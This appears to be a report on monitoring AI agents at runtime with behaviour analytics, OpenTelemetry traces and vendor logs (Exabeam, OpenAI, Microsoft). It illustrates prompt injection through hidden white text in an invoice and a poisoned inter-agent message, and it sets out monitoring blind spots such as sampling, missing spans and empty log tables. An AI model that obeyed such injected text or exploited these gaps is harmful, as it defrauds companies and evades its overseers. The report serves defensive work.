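# Runtime behaviour analytics for AI agents, and how it complements pre-deployment checks

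## What behaviour analytics for AI agents is and where it came from

Behaviour analytics for AI agents is a security practice in which a company records what its agents do in production, learns what is normal for each one, and flags or stops departures from that norm. It grew out of user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), which security teams adopted in the mid-2010s to build statistical profiles of people, accounts and machines. Security companies began adapting UEBA to agents in 2025, and most of the published information about the results comes from those companies.

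### An agent that processes invoices

In this report, an agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and making tool calls, with or without a person approving each step. A tool call is one request by the agent to act outside the model. For example, a company that receives a few hundred supplier invoices a week might give the routine ones to an agent. For a single invoice, the agent might make four tool calls: open the PDF attached to an email, look up the purchase order in the accounting database, enter a payment and write back to the supplier. The agent chooses the order of these steps as it works. If the purchase order number is missing, it may search the mailbox for it or ask the supplier, and a reviewer who read the agent's settings beforehand could not have predicted which.

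To do any of this, the agent needs an account. Its agent identity is the account it signs in with and to which the IT department grants permissions. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) explains that on Microsoft's platforms, each managed agent gets an identity in the company directory, with owners, sign-in logs and a risk score. Sometimes, though, the agent uses a person's account, which is called delegated access. For example, if a clerk in accounts payable starts the agent from her own chat window, it works with her permissions for that run. This can make the logs ambiguous, because a payment she entered by hand and a payment the agent entered for her may both appear under her name.

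Prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in content an agent reads, so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. For this agent, the obvious place to plant it is an invoice. Someone posing as a supplier adds a line in white type on a white page, telling the reader to replace the bank details on file before paying. The clerk would never see the line, but the model receives it with the rest of the text and may treat it as part of the job. If it does, the agent changes the supplier's record using its own usual account and a tool it is permitted to use, so every access check passes.

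### Watching employees and their accounts

Security teams faced a version of this problem long before language models, because a stolen password works as well for the thief as for its owner. Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on technology purchases, named the tools for it "user behavior analytics". According to Veriato's *User Behavior Analytics*, Gartner's market guide of August 2014 described this as a way to detect insider threats, targeted attacks and financial fraud. Gartner added "entity" to the name a year later, according to Warner's *User Behavior Analytics (UBA/UEBA)* (2019). Entities are things other than users, and the examples in IBM's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?* are servers, routers and internet-connected devices.

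*Market Guide for User and Entity Behavior Analytics* (Sadowski, Litan and colleagues, 2018) gives the clearest account of how the products worked. The tools took in event logs of what users and machines did, often from a SIEM (security information and event management, the system in which a security team collects and searches logs), and added context from staff directories and HR databases. They then built a baseline, a statistical description of normal activity, for each user over time and for groups of similar users. A bookkeeper who usually opens forty files a day and one night downloads four thousand departs from her own baseline. If every bookkeeper does the same in the last week of the financial year, comparing her with her peers explains the change. The output was typically a risk score from 0 to 100, so that analysts could start with the highest-scoring accounts instead of working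 through alerts one by one.

Buyers mostly wanted to catch employees who meant harm and outsiders who had taken over an employee's account, whom Gartner called compromised insiders. The method is much better at catching the outsiders. Logs contain little evidence of intent, and Sadowski and colleagues noted that the best products for finding malicious employees also analysed email content, performance reviews and social media. An outsider on a stolen account usually has to explore, signing in to servers and opening folders that the owner never uses. The account's activity then differs from its past activity, even if each step is permitted and matches no known attack pattern. These takeovers were also common enough to justify the expense. IBM's *What is user behavior analytics (UBA)?* cites the company's own threat index for the claim that criminals break into networks most often by abusing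 valid accounts.

Sadowski and colleagues reported that buyers found deployment took more time and labour than vendors promised, and that a trial needed at least 30 days for the software to learn a company's data. Profiling was still unproven against privileged users, developers and knowledgeable insiders, partly because their work is so irregular. And if a user was already misbehaving when profiling started, the baseline included the misbehaviour. Both of these weaknesses apply to agents. An agent with a broad, open-ended job has irregular work, much like a developer's, and a badly built agent misbehaves from its first day, so its baseline includes the misbehaviour.

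The Gartner analysts also expected UEBA to stop being a separate market by 2021 and to become part of other security products. Exabeam, which started as a UEBA specialist, was already selling its own SIEM by then. Behaviour analytics for agents has likewise arrived as a feature of systems that security teams already run.

### Why vendors carried the idea over to agents

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency defines an insider as "any person who has or had authorized access" to an organisation's resources (quoted in *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection*, 2025). An AI agent is not a person, but it otherwise fits the definition because it holds credentials, signs in to business systems and reads confidential data. Abdo (2026) calls agents insiders for this reason in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their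 speed*. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, explained the risk without attributing malice to the models, saying that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control.

An agent's speed makes its access more dangerous. Microsoft's *Insider risk management for agents* (2026), a product roadmap entry, likens agents to human insiders, "only with machine-speed data processing capabilities". A clerk fooled by a forged invoice might change one supplier's bank details before a colleague asks about it, while an agent following a malicious instruction could work through the whole queue in minutes.

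The main argument for behaviour analytics, though, is that permissions alone are not enough. Tight permissions are the usual defence against a misbehaving program, and Microsoft now proposes to limit an agent's permissions to those its current task needs. As Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions* (2026) points out, this reduces the risk without removing it, since an agent with entirely appropriate access can still meet a malicious instruction hidden in an outside document. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company with a product for this purpose, describes the hardest case as an agent that drifts or is manipulated without ever breaking a rule. As with a compromised insider, the account is valid and the action is permitted, so the remaining check is whether the agent usually does this.

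Vendors have adapted the old categories to agents. In *Securing the Future of Work*, Exabeam's product chief, Wilson (2025), sorts risky agents into malfunctioning, misaligned and hijacked. An invoice agent that pays the same bill twice is malfunctioning. If a carelessly written prompt leads it to email staff bank details to a supplier, it is misaligned in his sense, which is narrower than the one used in AI safety research. The agent that obeys the white text is hijacked. A baseline has a fair chance of exposing the hijacked agent, whose activity changes when the attack begins, but it is less likely to expose a fault that was there from the start.

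It is an open question how well the analogy with employees holds. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025), a paper proposing a security architecture for agents, says that programmed objectives and constraints make agents more predictable than people in some ways but also allow more sophisticated evasion. It describes telling legitimate adaptation from compromise as the hard part. Employees already pose a similar difficulty. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on AI in cybersecurity, describes insider detection as laborious to maintain because each user's habits shift. Telling an attack from unusual but honest work requires knowing the person's role, current task and data, and existing systems produce far more false positives than analysts can review.

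In a survey of 525 security professionals by Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural security software, 87% said that baselining was mostly or fully in operation at their organisation, yet 43.6% had difficulty defining normal behaviour for agents. In IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining ‘normal’ agent behavior*, Patricia Titus of Abnormal AI attributed this difficulty to missing inventories and governance, and said that current tools focus more on human behaviour. The survey relied on self-ratings and did not test anyone's systems, so its figures measure respondents' confidence.

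### Exabeam's releases, and the same idea under other names

"Agent Behavior Analytics", capitalized, is the name of Exabeam's product. Exabeam has documented its steps more fully than most companies, so its announcements provide a usable timeline, though they are the company's own account and may be biased in its favour.

- On 9 September 2025 Exabeam (2025) announced that its platform would take in records from Google Agentspace, Google's product for running agents inside companies, and from Model Armor, Google's filter for prompts and answers.
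- On 6 January 2026 Exabeam (2026) added a single timeline for investigating AI activity and an overview of how well a company has secured its use of AI. Agentspace had by then become Gemini Enterprise.
- On 1 April 2026 Exabeam (2026) extended the product to ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, with profiles of request volumes, token usage (the amount of text a model processes), tool calls, web sessions and outbound activity. In a separate release Exabeam covered agents that companies build themselves with Google's Agent Development Kit.
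- On 1 July 2026 Exabeam (2026) added Anthropic's Claude and reported that it had doubled its AI-focused detections to 90.
- In October 2026 came a deeper link to Claude Enterprise, which, according to Help Net Security's *Exabeam brings AI-assisted security investigations to data that must stay on-premises* (2026), puts prompts, tool calls and actions on one timeline.

The announcements of September, January, April and July give no detection rate or false-alarm rate. Ninety detections means that the software looks for ninety kinds of event, which doesn't show how many attacks it would catch. The September release also cites a survey in which 93% of organisations had "either experienced or anticipate" a rise in AI-driven insider threats, a figure that combines organisations that have seen a rise with those that only expect one. In April Exabeam claimed complete coverage of the ways to attack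 an agent. The claim rests partly on a top-ten list of agent risks from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software security risks. Wilson co-chairs OWASP's project on generative AI security. Techzine's *Exabeam now monitors AI agents in ChatGPT, Copilot, and Gemini* observed that covering the list does not amount to covering everything.

Exabeam says it was the first to apply UEBA to agents. No independent source establishes this, and the company has competitors. Microsoft documents a feature of Entra ID Protection, its service for spotting risky accounts, that sets a baseline for an agent's normal activity and marks the agent as risky when it departs from it. These detections are all offline, meaning the service analyses logs after the action has happened. Microsoft has also added agent-specific risk indicators and behavioural analytics to Purview Insider Risk Management, which began as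 a tool for watching employees. CrowdStrike announced Agent Insider Threat Detection for the fourth quarter of 2026. It learns the normal behaviour of both the agent and the person who runs it, which makes sense where delegated access makes it hard to tell their actions apart.

### Debugging records, content filters and configuration review

People easily confuse behaviour analytics with observability, since the two can use the same data. For observability, developers record an agent's model calls, tool calls, timings, errors and costs to find out why a run failed or cost too much. Exabeam offers separate tools for the two jobs. Its open-source library Observra captures agent activity and puts it into a common format, and Agent Behavior Analytics searches that activity for misuse. In the hijacked invoice run, every tool call returns without an error and the run finishes on time, so a developer's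 dashboard shows it as a success. Comparing the run with the agent's history would flag it, because the agent had never previously changed bank details right before a payment.

A content filter checks the text of a prompt or an answer against some definition of unacceptable text, while behaviour analytics compares actions with earlier actions. Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls* makes a similar distinction between two of the company's products. Communication compliance looks for inappropriate content in individual conversations, and Insider Risk Management looks for risky patterns in an agent's activity over time. In April 2026, Wilson argued that guardrails against prompt injection do not address a compromised agent whose activity looks legitimate. This is too strong, because a filter that caught the white text would have stopped the invoice attack before it began.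 The release containing his remark also advertises prompt-injection detection. Products combine the two methods, and in Exabeam's Google integration the records of a content filter feed the analytics.

Configuration review compares what an agent can do with what its job requires, and a company can carry it out before the agent has done anything. Exabeam also offers an open-source tool for this, Praxen, which checks an agent's permissions, tools and controls against a written statement of its role. A reviewer of the invoice agent might notice that it can edit supplier records when its job only requires reading them. If the company removes that permission, the white text can't make the agent change those records.

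A company therefore needs to check both whether it built the right agent and whether the agent is behaving as intended now. If updating supplier records is a proper part of the agent's job, a reviewer will rightly approve the permission, but the poisoned invoice can still arrive six months later. If the agent has no reason to use the payroll database but has read from it every night since it went live, its baseline will include those reads, and they will look normal.

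## The record an agent leaves when it runs

The usual record of an agent run is a trace, which covers the run from the request that started it to the final result. A trace consists of spans, each describing one step, such as a model call or tool call, with its time, inputs and outcome. A security team needs a record of the steps and their order to notice, for example, that a hijacked invoice agent changed a supplier's bank details just before a payment.

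### One invoice, ten spans

Suppose the clerk in accounts payable asks the agent, from her own chat window, to deal with an invoice that arrived this morning. The agent reads the email, looks up the supplier, checks the invoice database for the purchase order and drafts a payment for her to approve. The trace might look like this, with illustrative times and token counts:

```
invoke_agent invoice-agent         13.4 s
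├─ chat                             1.9 s   1,200 tokens in,  60 out
├─ execute_tool read_mailbox        0.8 s
├─ chat                             2.4 s   4,900 tokens in,  70 out
├─ execute_tool find_supplier       0.3 s
├─ chat                             2.0 s   5,200 tokens in,  65 out
├─ execute_tool query_invoices      0.5 s
├─ chat                             2.6 s   5,900 tokens in, 110 out
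├─ execute_tool draft_payment       0.6 s
└─ chat                             2.1 s   6,100 tokens in,  90 out
```

The names follow OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains shared formats for the records software produces. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes the same structure in a real trace from the coding assistant VS Code Copilot, with one `invoke_agent` span at the top and `chat` and `execute_tool` spans beneath it. The model appears five times here because the agent's software calls it again after every tool call, sending the conversation so far and the new result.

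The top span covers the whole run. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, it can hold the agent's name, ID and version, the model, the total tokens, a conversation ID and, if the run failed, the type of error. An analyst can use the version to tell which build of the agent ran, and the conversation ID to find earlier runs in the same chat. Those earlier runs are useful because, as Microsoft points out, some attacks unfold over many turns that each look harmless. The standard fields don't include the user, so a developer who wants the clerk's name in the trace has to add it.

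Each `chat` span holds the model's name, the token counts and the reason the model stopped, which is either to call a tool or because it had finished. Input rises from 1,200 to 4,900 tokens between the first two model calls, and only 60 of the extra tokens are the model's own output, so the mailbox returned about 3,600 tokens of new text. If this supplier's emails normally add 900, an analyst can tell that this one was unusual even if they can't read it. A single line of white text would add too few tokens to notice this way. The spans don't record why the model chose a step. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, notes that they do not expose a model's private reasoning.

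An `execute_tool` span holds the tool's name and type, an ID for the call, its duration and any error. Repeated permission errors on `query_invoices`, for instance, would suggest that the agent was trying to reach data outside its access. The arguments passed to the tool and the result it returned are optional, and they make a large difference:

| Span | Arguments and result | What an analyst can infer without them | What they add |
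|---|---|---|---|
| `read_mailbox` | Message ID; text of the email and invoice | The agent read mail before doing anything else | Which message it read, and whether the message contained instructions |
| `find_supplier` | Supplier name; supplier record with bank details | The agent looked up a supplier | Whether the record matches the invoice |
| `query_invoices` | Purchase order number; amount and past payments | The agent checked the database before drafting | Whether it asked for one order or the whole table |
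| `draft_payment` | Payee account and amount; ID of the draft | The agent drafted one payment, after the usual checks | Who would receive the money |

In the hijacked run, the trace would contain two more spans: a call to a tool such as `update_supplier` and the model call after it. The tool's name alone would raise suspicion, but only because the developer gave that action its own tool. If the agent did all its accounting work through a single tool, `accounting_api`, the lookup, the change of bank details and the payment would all carry the same name, and only their arguments would distinguish them.

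### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions for generative AI define the names and meanings of these fields. They're needed because, as Wang puts it, two teams can both produce valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what a model call means. Without them, a security team that collects traces from ten agents built on four frameworks would have to translate each format before comparing the traces.

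Besides the three span types in the example, the conventions define types for creating an agent, retrieving documents and generating embeddings (numerical representations of text that search systems use). They also cover metrics, such as token use over time, and events, which can carry message content separately from the trace. Other conventions cover the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to outside tools, and include a way to pass the trace's identifier to the tool's server so that the server's spans can join the same trace.

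The conventions are not final. OpenTelemetry moved them from its main repository to a separate one in June 2026. Wang reports that on 21 August 2026 they were still labelled "Development" there and had no official release. The old pages now carry a notice that the material has moved, which readers can mistake for a sign that the project has abandoned it.

The conventions are unfinished, so field names still change. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in each release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. To avoid breaking existing dashboards, OpenTelemetry told makers of existing recording software to keep producing the old version unless the user opts into the new one. A company can therefore have some agents that use the old field name and others that use the new one. A detection rule that looks only for the new name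 will miss the agents that use the old one, and because it won't produce an error, it will appear to have nothing to report.

Several of the recent additions are for systems in which agents work together. In *Azure AI Foundry*, a Microsoft employee writing as paulshealy (2025) described proposals that Microsoft had developed with Outshift, Cisco's incubation unit. They included spans for dividing a job into tasks, planning, managing memory and communication between agents. They also included fields for tool arguments and results and an event for evaluation scores, and the conventions now have both. Version 1.41 added `invoke_workflow`, a span that covers several agents working through a process fixed in code, and distinguished calls to an agent running elsewhere from calls to one inside the same program. Wang also lists planning and memory operations in the new repository. But the last list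 of operations in the main repository, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, has no separate type for a task or for a message between agents.

An attack can spread from one agent to another through their messages. Microsoft gives the example of an email agent that asks a research agent for information. The research agent fetches a web page containing hidden instructions and passes the text back. The email agent trusts the reply and forwards confidential documents to the attacker. To reconstruct this, an investigator needs to know where each piece of text came from and where it went next. Microsoft recommends recording both the source of the text and how much the system trusted it. The conventions have fields for the IDs of data sources and retrieved documents, but none for trust.

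### Five groups of signals

A trace is only one of the records a security team can use. The mailbox, the accounting system and the company directory keep logs of their own, and which of them a customer can see depends on the product. Together they supply five groups of signals:

- Identity and permission events record which account signed in, what it was allowed to do and who granted the permission. Most come from the company directory. For the invoice run, they would include the clerk's sign-in and her consent for the agent to read her mailbox.
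- Tool and data access covers which tools the agent called and which files, tables or messages it opened. The tool names come from the trace, and the systems on the receiving end often log the same access in more detail.
- Volume and timing includes token counts, durations, the number of tool calls and the time of day.
- Content of prompts and outputs means the clerk's request, the text of the email, the agent's instructions and the model's replies.
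- Lifecycle events record when someone creates an agent, changes its instructions, gives it a new tool or retires it. OpenTelemetry has a span for creating an agent and a field for its version, but its main list has no operation for changing or deleting one, so those events have to come from the platform's administration log.

A company can use identity events, volume and timing, and lifecycle events without storing content. For example, a new version number may explain why an agent doubled its tool calls overnight, though finding out what changed would require the old and new instructions. Tool and data access can be tracked partly without content. The tool's name and the time of the call are metadata (facts about a step that leave out its text), but the arguments can hold the same bank details as the email. The fourth group is content by definition. A company can still get some use from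 it without keeping it, by having a filter or another model read the text, store a score and discard the rest. OpenTelemetry has standard fields for the score, its label and a written explanation, though the explanation could repeat sensitive text.

Metadata is enough for a fair amount of behaviour analytics. Microsoft suggests building baselines from the frequency of tool calls, the volume of retrieved data, token consumption and the distribution of evaluation scores, all of which are numbers. However, it gives no measurements of how many attacks such baselines catch.

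### When the log names only the clerk

When the agent uses the clerk's delegated access, the mailbox and accounting system logs may record only the clerk's name. The trace identifies the agent, but it doesn't identify the clerk unless the developer added a field for that.

An analyst can often match the two records by time. If the trace has a `draft_payment` span at 10:14:32 and the accounting system has a draft under the clerk's name in the same second, the agent probably made it. This is unreliable when the systems' clocks disagree or when the clerk is entering payments herself while the agent works. Matching is much safer if the accounting system logs the application that sent the request as well as the user, or if both systems record a shared identifier. The ambiguity disappears if the agent signs in under its own agent identity, but then the logs may no longer show which employee asked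 for the work.

Misattribution also distorts baselines. If the agent opens three hundred supplier records a day under the clerk's name, three hundred a day becomes normal for her, and someone who steals her password can open just as many without standing out. If ten clerks share the agent, its activity is spread over ten people and it has no baseline of its own.

A record of which agent acted for which user doesn't show whether anyone approved the action. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* observes that the OpenTelemetry conventions identify the software that ran but have no field for who authorised it, whether policy permitted a tool call, or whether a person approved it. In the example, the clerk's approval of the draft may be the most important event in the process, but it has no standard place in the trace. TinyFish argues that the format's designers built it for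 developers looking for bugs, whereas an auditor needs evidence of permission. That seems right, and it is a problem for Microsoft's guidance. Microsoft's *Observability for Generative AI and agentic AI systems* tells companies to log identity and permissions with each run, but also to use the OpenTelemetry conventions, which have no standard fields for the user or the permissions in force.

Some tools can't reliably log who called them because they don't authenticate callers. TinyFish cites a paper reporting a scan of roughly 2,000 MCP servers, all of which lacked authentication. This figure is second-hand and may not represent the servers that companies use internally.

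### Storing content or only metadata

By default, OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out the agent's instructions, the messages, and the tool arguments and results. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* attributes this to storage costs, regulation and the need to control who can read user data. Access control matters because storing the invoice agent's full traces would effectively put a second copy of the accounts payable mailbox, including every supplier's bank details, in a system that developers open to find out why something is slow.

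Security teams still have good reasons to want the text. Microsoft advises logging prompts and responses because they are often the earliest sign of a new kind of attack, and because they can show when an agent stops following its user and starts obeying text it has retrieved. In the hijacked run, metadata could show that the agent changed a bank account, but only the content would include the white text that caused the change. If the attacker's line had instead told the agent to put a different account number in the draft, the agent would have called the same tools in the same order as usual, and a metadata-only trace would have looked normal.

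So metadata can support an alert, but an investigation will often need content. Under the conventions, a developer can record the text on the spans themselves, which OpenTelemetry considers best where volumes are manageable and any privacy rules are met, as in testing. For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, it recommends storing the text separately and leaving a reference on the span. The separate store can have its own access rules, so that an analyst opens the email only after an alert.

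The conventions also let a company's own code alter content before storing it, so the company could keep only the supplier's ID and a coded fingerprint of the account number. A changed fingerprint would show that the payment was going to a different account without revealing which one. The developer has to set this up for each tool and guess in advance which arguments an attacker will change.

Even a company that stores content may not have all of it. Recording software can cut long messages short, which may remove a hidden instruction at the end of an invoice. Many teams also save money by keeping only a sample of traces. A random sample of one run in ten may be plenty for debugging, but it has a 90% chance of missing a single poisoned run. OpenTelemetry recommends that any code uploading content to separate storage run even when the trace is not sampled.

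### Steps that leave no span

A span exists only if someone wrote code to produce it. Many agent frameworks come with such code, but OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans by hand for any tool calls that the automatic recording misses. If the invoice agent's developer adds a function that sends each PDF to an outside text-recognition service but forgets the span, the trace will not show that a third party is receiving the company's invoices, except perhaps through a gap in the timing. In the example above, the nine lower spans account for 13.2 of the run's 13.4 seconds, leaving only 0.2 seconds unexplained. A four-second gap would be worth investigating, though a slow network could also cause one.

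A broad tool can hide steps in a similar way. If the agent has a tool that runs code, one `execute_tool` span may cover a script that opened fifty files and sent a web request. Unless the developer also instruments the script, an investigator has to look for those actions in the file system and network logs. An agent that runs as a remote service can hide steps too, because the calling program can record only the request and the answer unless the service provides the steps in between.

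Products also differ in how much they record. According to OpenTelemetry, VS Code Copilot produces traces, metrics and events for every interaction. OpenAI's Codex exports log events and metrics, and Anthropic's Claude Code does the same, with traces still in beta. An analyst who has only log events may have to reconstruct the order of steps, which a trace's span tree would show directly.

Microsoft proposes that companies measure the proportion of their AI systems that send logs and traces to a monitoring system, and the proportion of known attack scenarios that those records cover. The first measure requires a complete list of agents, which many organisations lack. The second is more useful for assessing a single agent, because an agent can produce thousands of spans a day without recording the one field that would reveal a changed bank account.

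A team can partly check this record against the receiving systems' logs. For example, it can compare the payments in the accounting system with the `draft_payment` spans in the traces. A payment without a matching span came either from a person or from a step that nobody instrumented. Under delegated access, both kinds of payment may carry the clerk's name, so the team may have to ask her which it was.

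## What organisations can see in ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini

A developer who builds an agent from scratch can add a missing span, but a company that runs its invoice agent inside ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot or Gemini has to work with the records the provider supplies. These depend on the product, the licence and several settings. On the right plan, OpenAI and Microsoft both record an agent's tool use as well as its conversations. When an employee uses a personal account, the employer gets no records from the provider.

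### ChatGPT's compliance logs

OpenAI supplies records through its Compliance Platform. According to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, only ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu workspaces can use it. The platform offers log files that nobody can alter and a separate interface for looking up an item's current state. If someone changed the invoice agent's settings on Tuesday and changed them back on Wednesday, the organisation would check the log files to find out.

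Elastic, which sells search and security software, describes the log types in the documentation for its own ChatGPT integration:

- Sign-in logs cover logins and logouts, with the IP address, location and software used.
- App connection logs record who linked an outside app to ChatGPT, such as a mailbox, and who unlinked it.
- App logs record each request to a connected app, including the user, the conversation, the text of the request and any items the app returned.
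- Workspace agent logs record who created, changed, published or deleted an agent. They also cover its runs, its use of memory, its connector calls (requests to connected apps) and the triggers that start it.
- Codex logs cover OpenAI's coding agent, including its prompts, responses, tool calls and token use. A separate log covers Codex's security scans.
- Audit logs record administrative changes, such as new roles and workspace policies.
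- Conversation logs contain the messages between users and ChatGPT.

Fivetran's *OpenAI Compliance Platform*, documentation for a tool that copies data between systems, also lists tables for a spreadsheet plug-in and for memory.

Suppose the company builds its invoice agent as a workspace agent, OpenAI's term for an agent that colleagues build and share in ChatGPT. After the hijacked run, the agent log should show the run and its connector calls. The app log has fields for the request and the results, so an investigator might find the white text the mailbox returned and the new account number the agent sent to the accounting system. The company would be wise to check with a test run that an agent's calls appear in the app log in as much detail as calls from an ordinary chat.

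The Codex log even has a field for whether someone approved or denied a suggested tool call, which the OpenTelemetry conventions lack.

#### Getting the logs into a SIEM

The log files are plain text, with one event per line, and each file covers a window of time. A SIEM requests a list of new files from OpenAI, downloads them and imports the events. OpenAI (2025) publishes scripts for companies that want to do this themselves. When OpenAI launched the log platform in December 2025, it promised a delay of minutes. The time between the SIEM's requests adds to that delay. The total is short enough for an investigation the same morning but too long to stop a hijacked agent from changing a supplier's bank details.

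OpenAI keeps the logs for 30 days, so a company that wants a longer history has to download them continuously. A company that connects its SIEM today gets just about enough history to cover the minimum learning period that Gartner's analysts gave, but not enough to investigate an attack that began months ago. The SIEM can retrieve the events it missed during a week-long outage, but if an outage lasts more than 30 days, the oldest events are permanently lost.

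Only a workspace owner can grant permission to read conversation messages, while an ordinary administrator can grant access to some other categories, including the app logs. These permissions don't cleanly separate content from metadata, because an app log can contain the email that a connector returned. Locking a chat with a PIN hides it only inside ChatGPT, and its messages still appear in the compliance logs.

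A change in 2026 may have left some companies without conversation records. OpenAI introduced a new system for conversation logs on 5 March and removed the old one on 5 June, so any integration that had not been updated would have stopped receiving messages. OpenAI lists Relativity, which makes legal search software, as the only partner that supports the new conversation logs, and says all partners can receive the other log types. However, Elastic says it collects conversation messages from the new platform. Its integration is at version 0.1.0, so OpenAI may not have updated its list yet. A customer of either company can check by sending a test message and looking for it in the SIEM.

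#### ChatGPT Business

Smaller companies often use ChatGPT Business, which doesn't include the Compliance Platform, so they can't use the compliance logs to build a baseline in their own SIEM. They can still check the invoice agent manually in ChatGPT's admin console. According to OpenAI, administrators on Business, Enterprise and Edu plans have been able to view agents' activity and usage there since May 2026, when workspace agents became generally available.

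### From a Copilot Studio agent to Defender and Purview

Microsoft splits the same job across several products. Copilot Studio is a tool for building agents with little or no code. Agent 365, which became generally available on 1 May 2026 according to Perina (2026), keeps a register of a company's agents and gathers records of what they do. Defender looks for attacks, and Purview covers sensitive data and compliance.

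LevelBlue's *Monitoring Agents and SaaS AI Platforms with Microsoft Agent 365 [Part 1]*, a guide from a company that runs security monitoring for its clients, traces the route between them. For an invoice agent built in Copilot Studio, it goes roughly like this:

1. The clerk starts the agent. Copilot Studio has already registered the agent's identity, and it sends records of the run without any extra code.
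2. Agent 365's observability service receives the records. This service builds on OpenTelemetry, and Microsoft says that it captures sessions, tool calls and errors.
3. A connector in Defender, confusingly named "Microsoft 365", passes the activity to CloudAppEvents, a table that analysts can search. A second connector, named "Agent 365", supplies alerts about possible attacks.
4. Purview records prompts and responses in the company's audit log, with references to the Microsoft 365 files that the agent opened and any sensitivity labels on them.

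CloudAppEvents has separate event types for starting an agent, calling a model and calling a tool. Its records can include the user, the agent and the conversation. This solves much of the problem with delegated access, because an analyst can see that the clerk started the run and the invoice agent carried it out.

Despite its name, `AgentId` holds the caller's ID, so it contains only zeros when a person starts the run. The invoice agent's ID is in `TargetAgentId`. LevelBlue warns that searching on `AgentId` alone misses every run that a human started, which could be all the runs of an agent that clerks start from a chat window.

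For agents registered in Agent 365, Microsoft says Purview's audit records cover exchanges with people, tools and other agents. Purview's legal searches and its retention settings for prompts and responses cover only exchanges between agents and people. If an email agent received a poisoned reply from a research agent, an investigator should start with the audit log, because a legal search might not find the message.

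According to Microsoft, an administrator must also have a particular viewer role to read the text of prompts and responses in Purview's activity screens.

#### Licences and delays

The company needs an Agent 365 licence assigned to at least one user. LevelBlue found that an unassigned licence works no better than having none. Agent 365 comes with Microsoft 365 E7, a high-end subscription, or as an add-on for customers with E5 and Copilot. Microsoft says that using Purview to manage Copilot Studio agents on channels outside its own products also requires usage-based billing. An invoice agent that answers suppliers through the company's website could therefore cost more to monitor than one that works only in Teams.

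In LevelBlue's experience, activity takes minutes to hours to appear in Defender and the administration pages. Purview's reports are slower, and Microsoft advises waiting at least a day after setting up a policy before checking the results. In Defender, an analyst can search CloudAppEvents and write detection rules for it. A company with another SIEM needs an integration, such as the one for Microsoft Copilot that Exabeam announced in April 2026.

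LevelBlue also describes ways to send ChatGPT Enterprise data to Microsoft Purview and to Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, but says that Agent 365 shows ChatGPT Enterprise only as a "data source". A company that uses both OpenAI's and Microsoft's products may therefore have its chat records in one place but no single, complete register of its agents.

### The events table that stayed empty

In LevelBlue's lab, Agent 365 accepted an agent's records for days while CloudAppEvents stayed empty, because nobody had connected the "Microsoft 365" connector in Defender. The sending software could not detect the failure, since its confirmation came from the first service on the route and the break was further along. LevelBlue adds that this service can return a success code even when it discards everything it receives.

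LevelBlue gives few details of the test, and one lab can't show how often companies make this mistake. The test does show that the mistake is easy to miss, because a rule that searches an empty table produces no errors, just like a rule that looks for the wrong field name. The invoice agent would therefore look well behaved.

Custom agents have a similar weak point, because developers who connect them to Agent 365 have to turn on a setting that exports the records. Microsoft says that if the setting is off in the Python version, the software prints the records to the developer's console. The developer might then see activity on screen while the security team receives nothing.

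LevelBlue recommends running the agent once, waiting for the delay to pass and then searching CloudAppEvents for events that name both the agent and the user. It advises against relying on the dashboards because they lag. A company could schedule the same test every week, since a working connector may later stop working.

Microsoft says it enables auditing automatically for every agent instance in Agent 365, but LevelBlue warns that agents are not monitored by default. Both can be true, because Microsoft's setting covers the individual agent. The company still needs the licence, the connectors, and auditing switched on for its whole Microsoft account.

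### How Purview scores an agent

Purview's Insider Risk Management gives each agent it covers a risk level. Microsoft (2026) explained in a question-and-answer session in May that the tool checks what an agent accesses, produces and shares against a policy's indicators and behavioural baselines, then combines the results into a score. A customer then asked for a list of the indicators and for documentation.

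Microsoft's general guide to indicators describes how a policy works for people, and distinguishes triggering events from indicators. In a policy about departing employees, for example, the trigger might be a resignation date from the HR system. The policy doesn't score the employee until that trigger arrives. After that, indicators such as copying files to a USB stick or sharing them with outsiders raise the score.

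Microsoft's example of a triggering event for agents is data exfiltration, the removal of data from the company. When an agent instance triggers that event, the system starts to score its activity against the indicators the company has chosen. This suits an agent that sends a customer list to an outside address, but it suits the hijacked invoice agent less well, because changing a supplier's bank details doesn't remove any data. Purview may also not receive a record of the change if the accounting system isn't one of Microsoft's, unless the company brings that record in through a custom indicator.

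Another part of Purview, the "Risky AI usage" policy template, includes detection of prompt injection, so it might still flag the white text in the invoice. Microsoft gives no detection rate for it in this guidance.

Some signals also arrive late or not at all. Purview can use warnings from Entra, Microsoft's directory service, but only after someone confirms that the account was compromised or deals with the problem. Purview's indicator for serious data-loss alerts covers email and stored files, but not Copilot or Teams. An alert about an agent's Copilot conversation could therefore exist in Purview without raising the agent's score through that indicator.

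### Which agents the scoring covers

Microsoft's documents appear to conflict on whether a company has to add its agents by hand. In *Insider risk management for risky agents* (2025), a notice to administrators, Microsoft said it would automatically deploy a "Risky Agents" policy for all agents hosted on Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry, its platform for custom agents. An administrator can delete the policy or adjust its thresholds.

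In its training material, by contrast, Microsoft instructs administrators to name each agent instance in a policy and warns that agents don't inherit coverage from broader policies. The Agent 365 documentation also says that an administrator has to add an agent instance to an insider risk policy "as you would a user", although Microsoft turns on auditing and the detection of sensitive data automatically.

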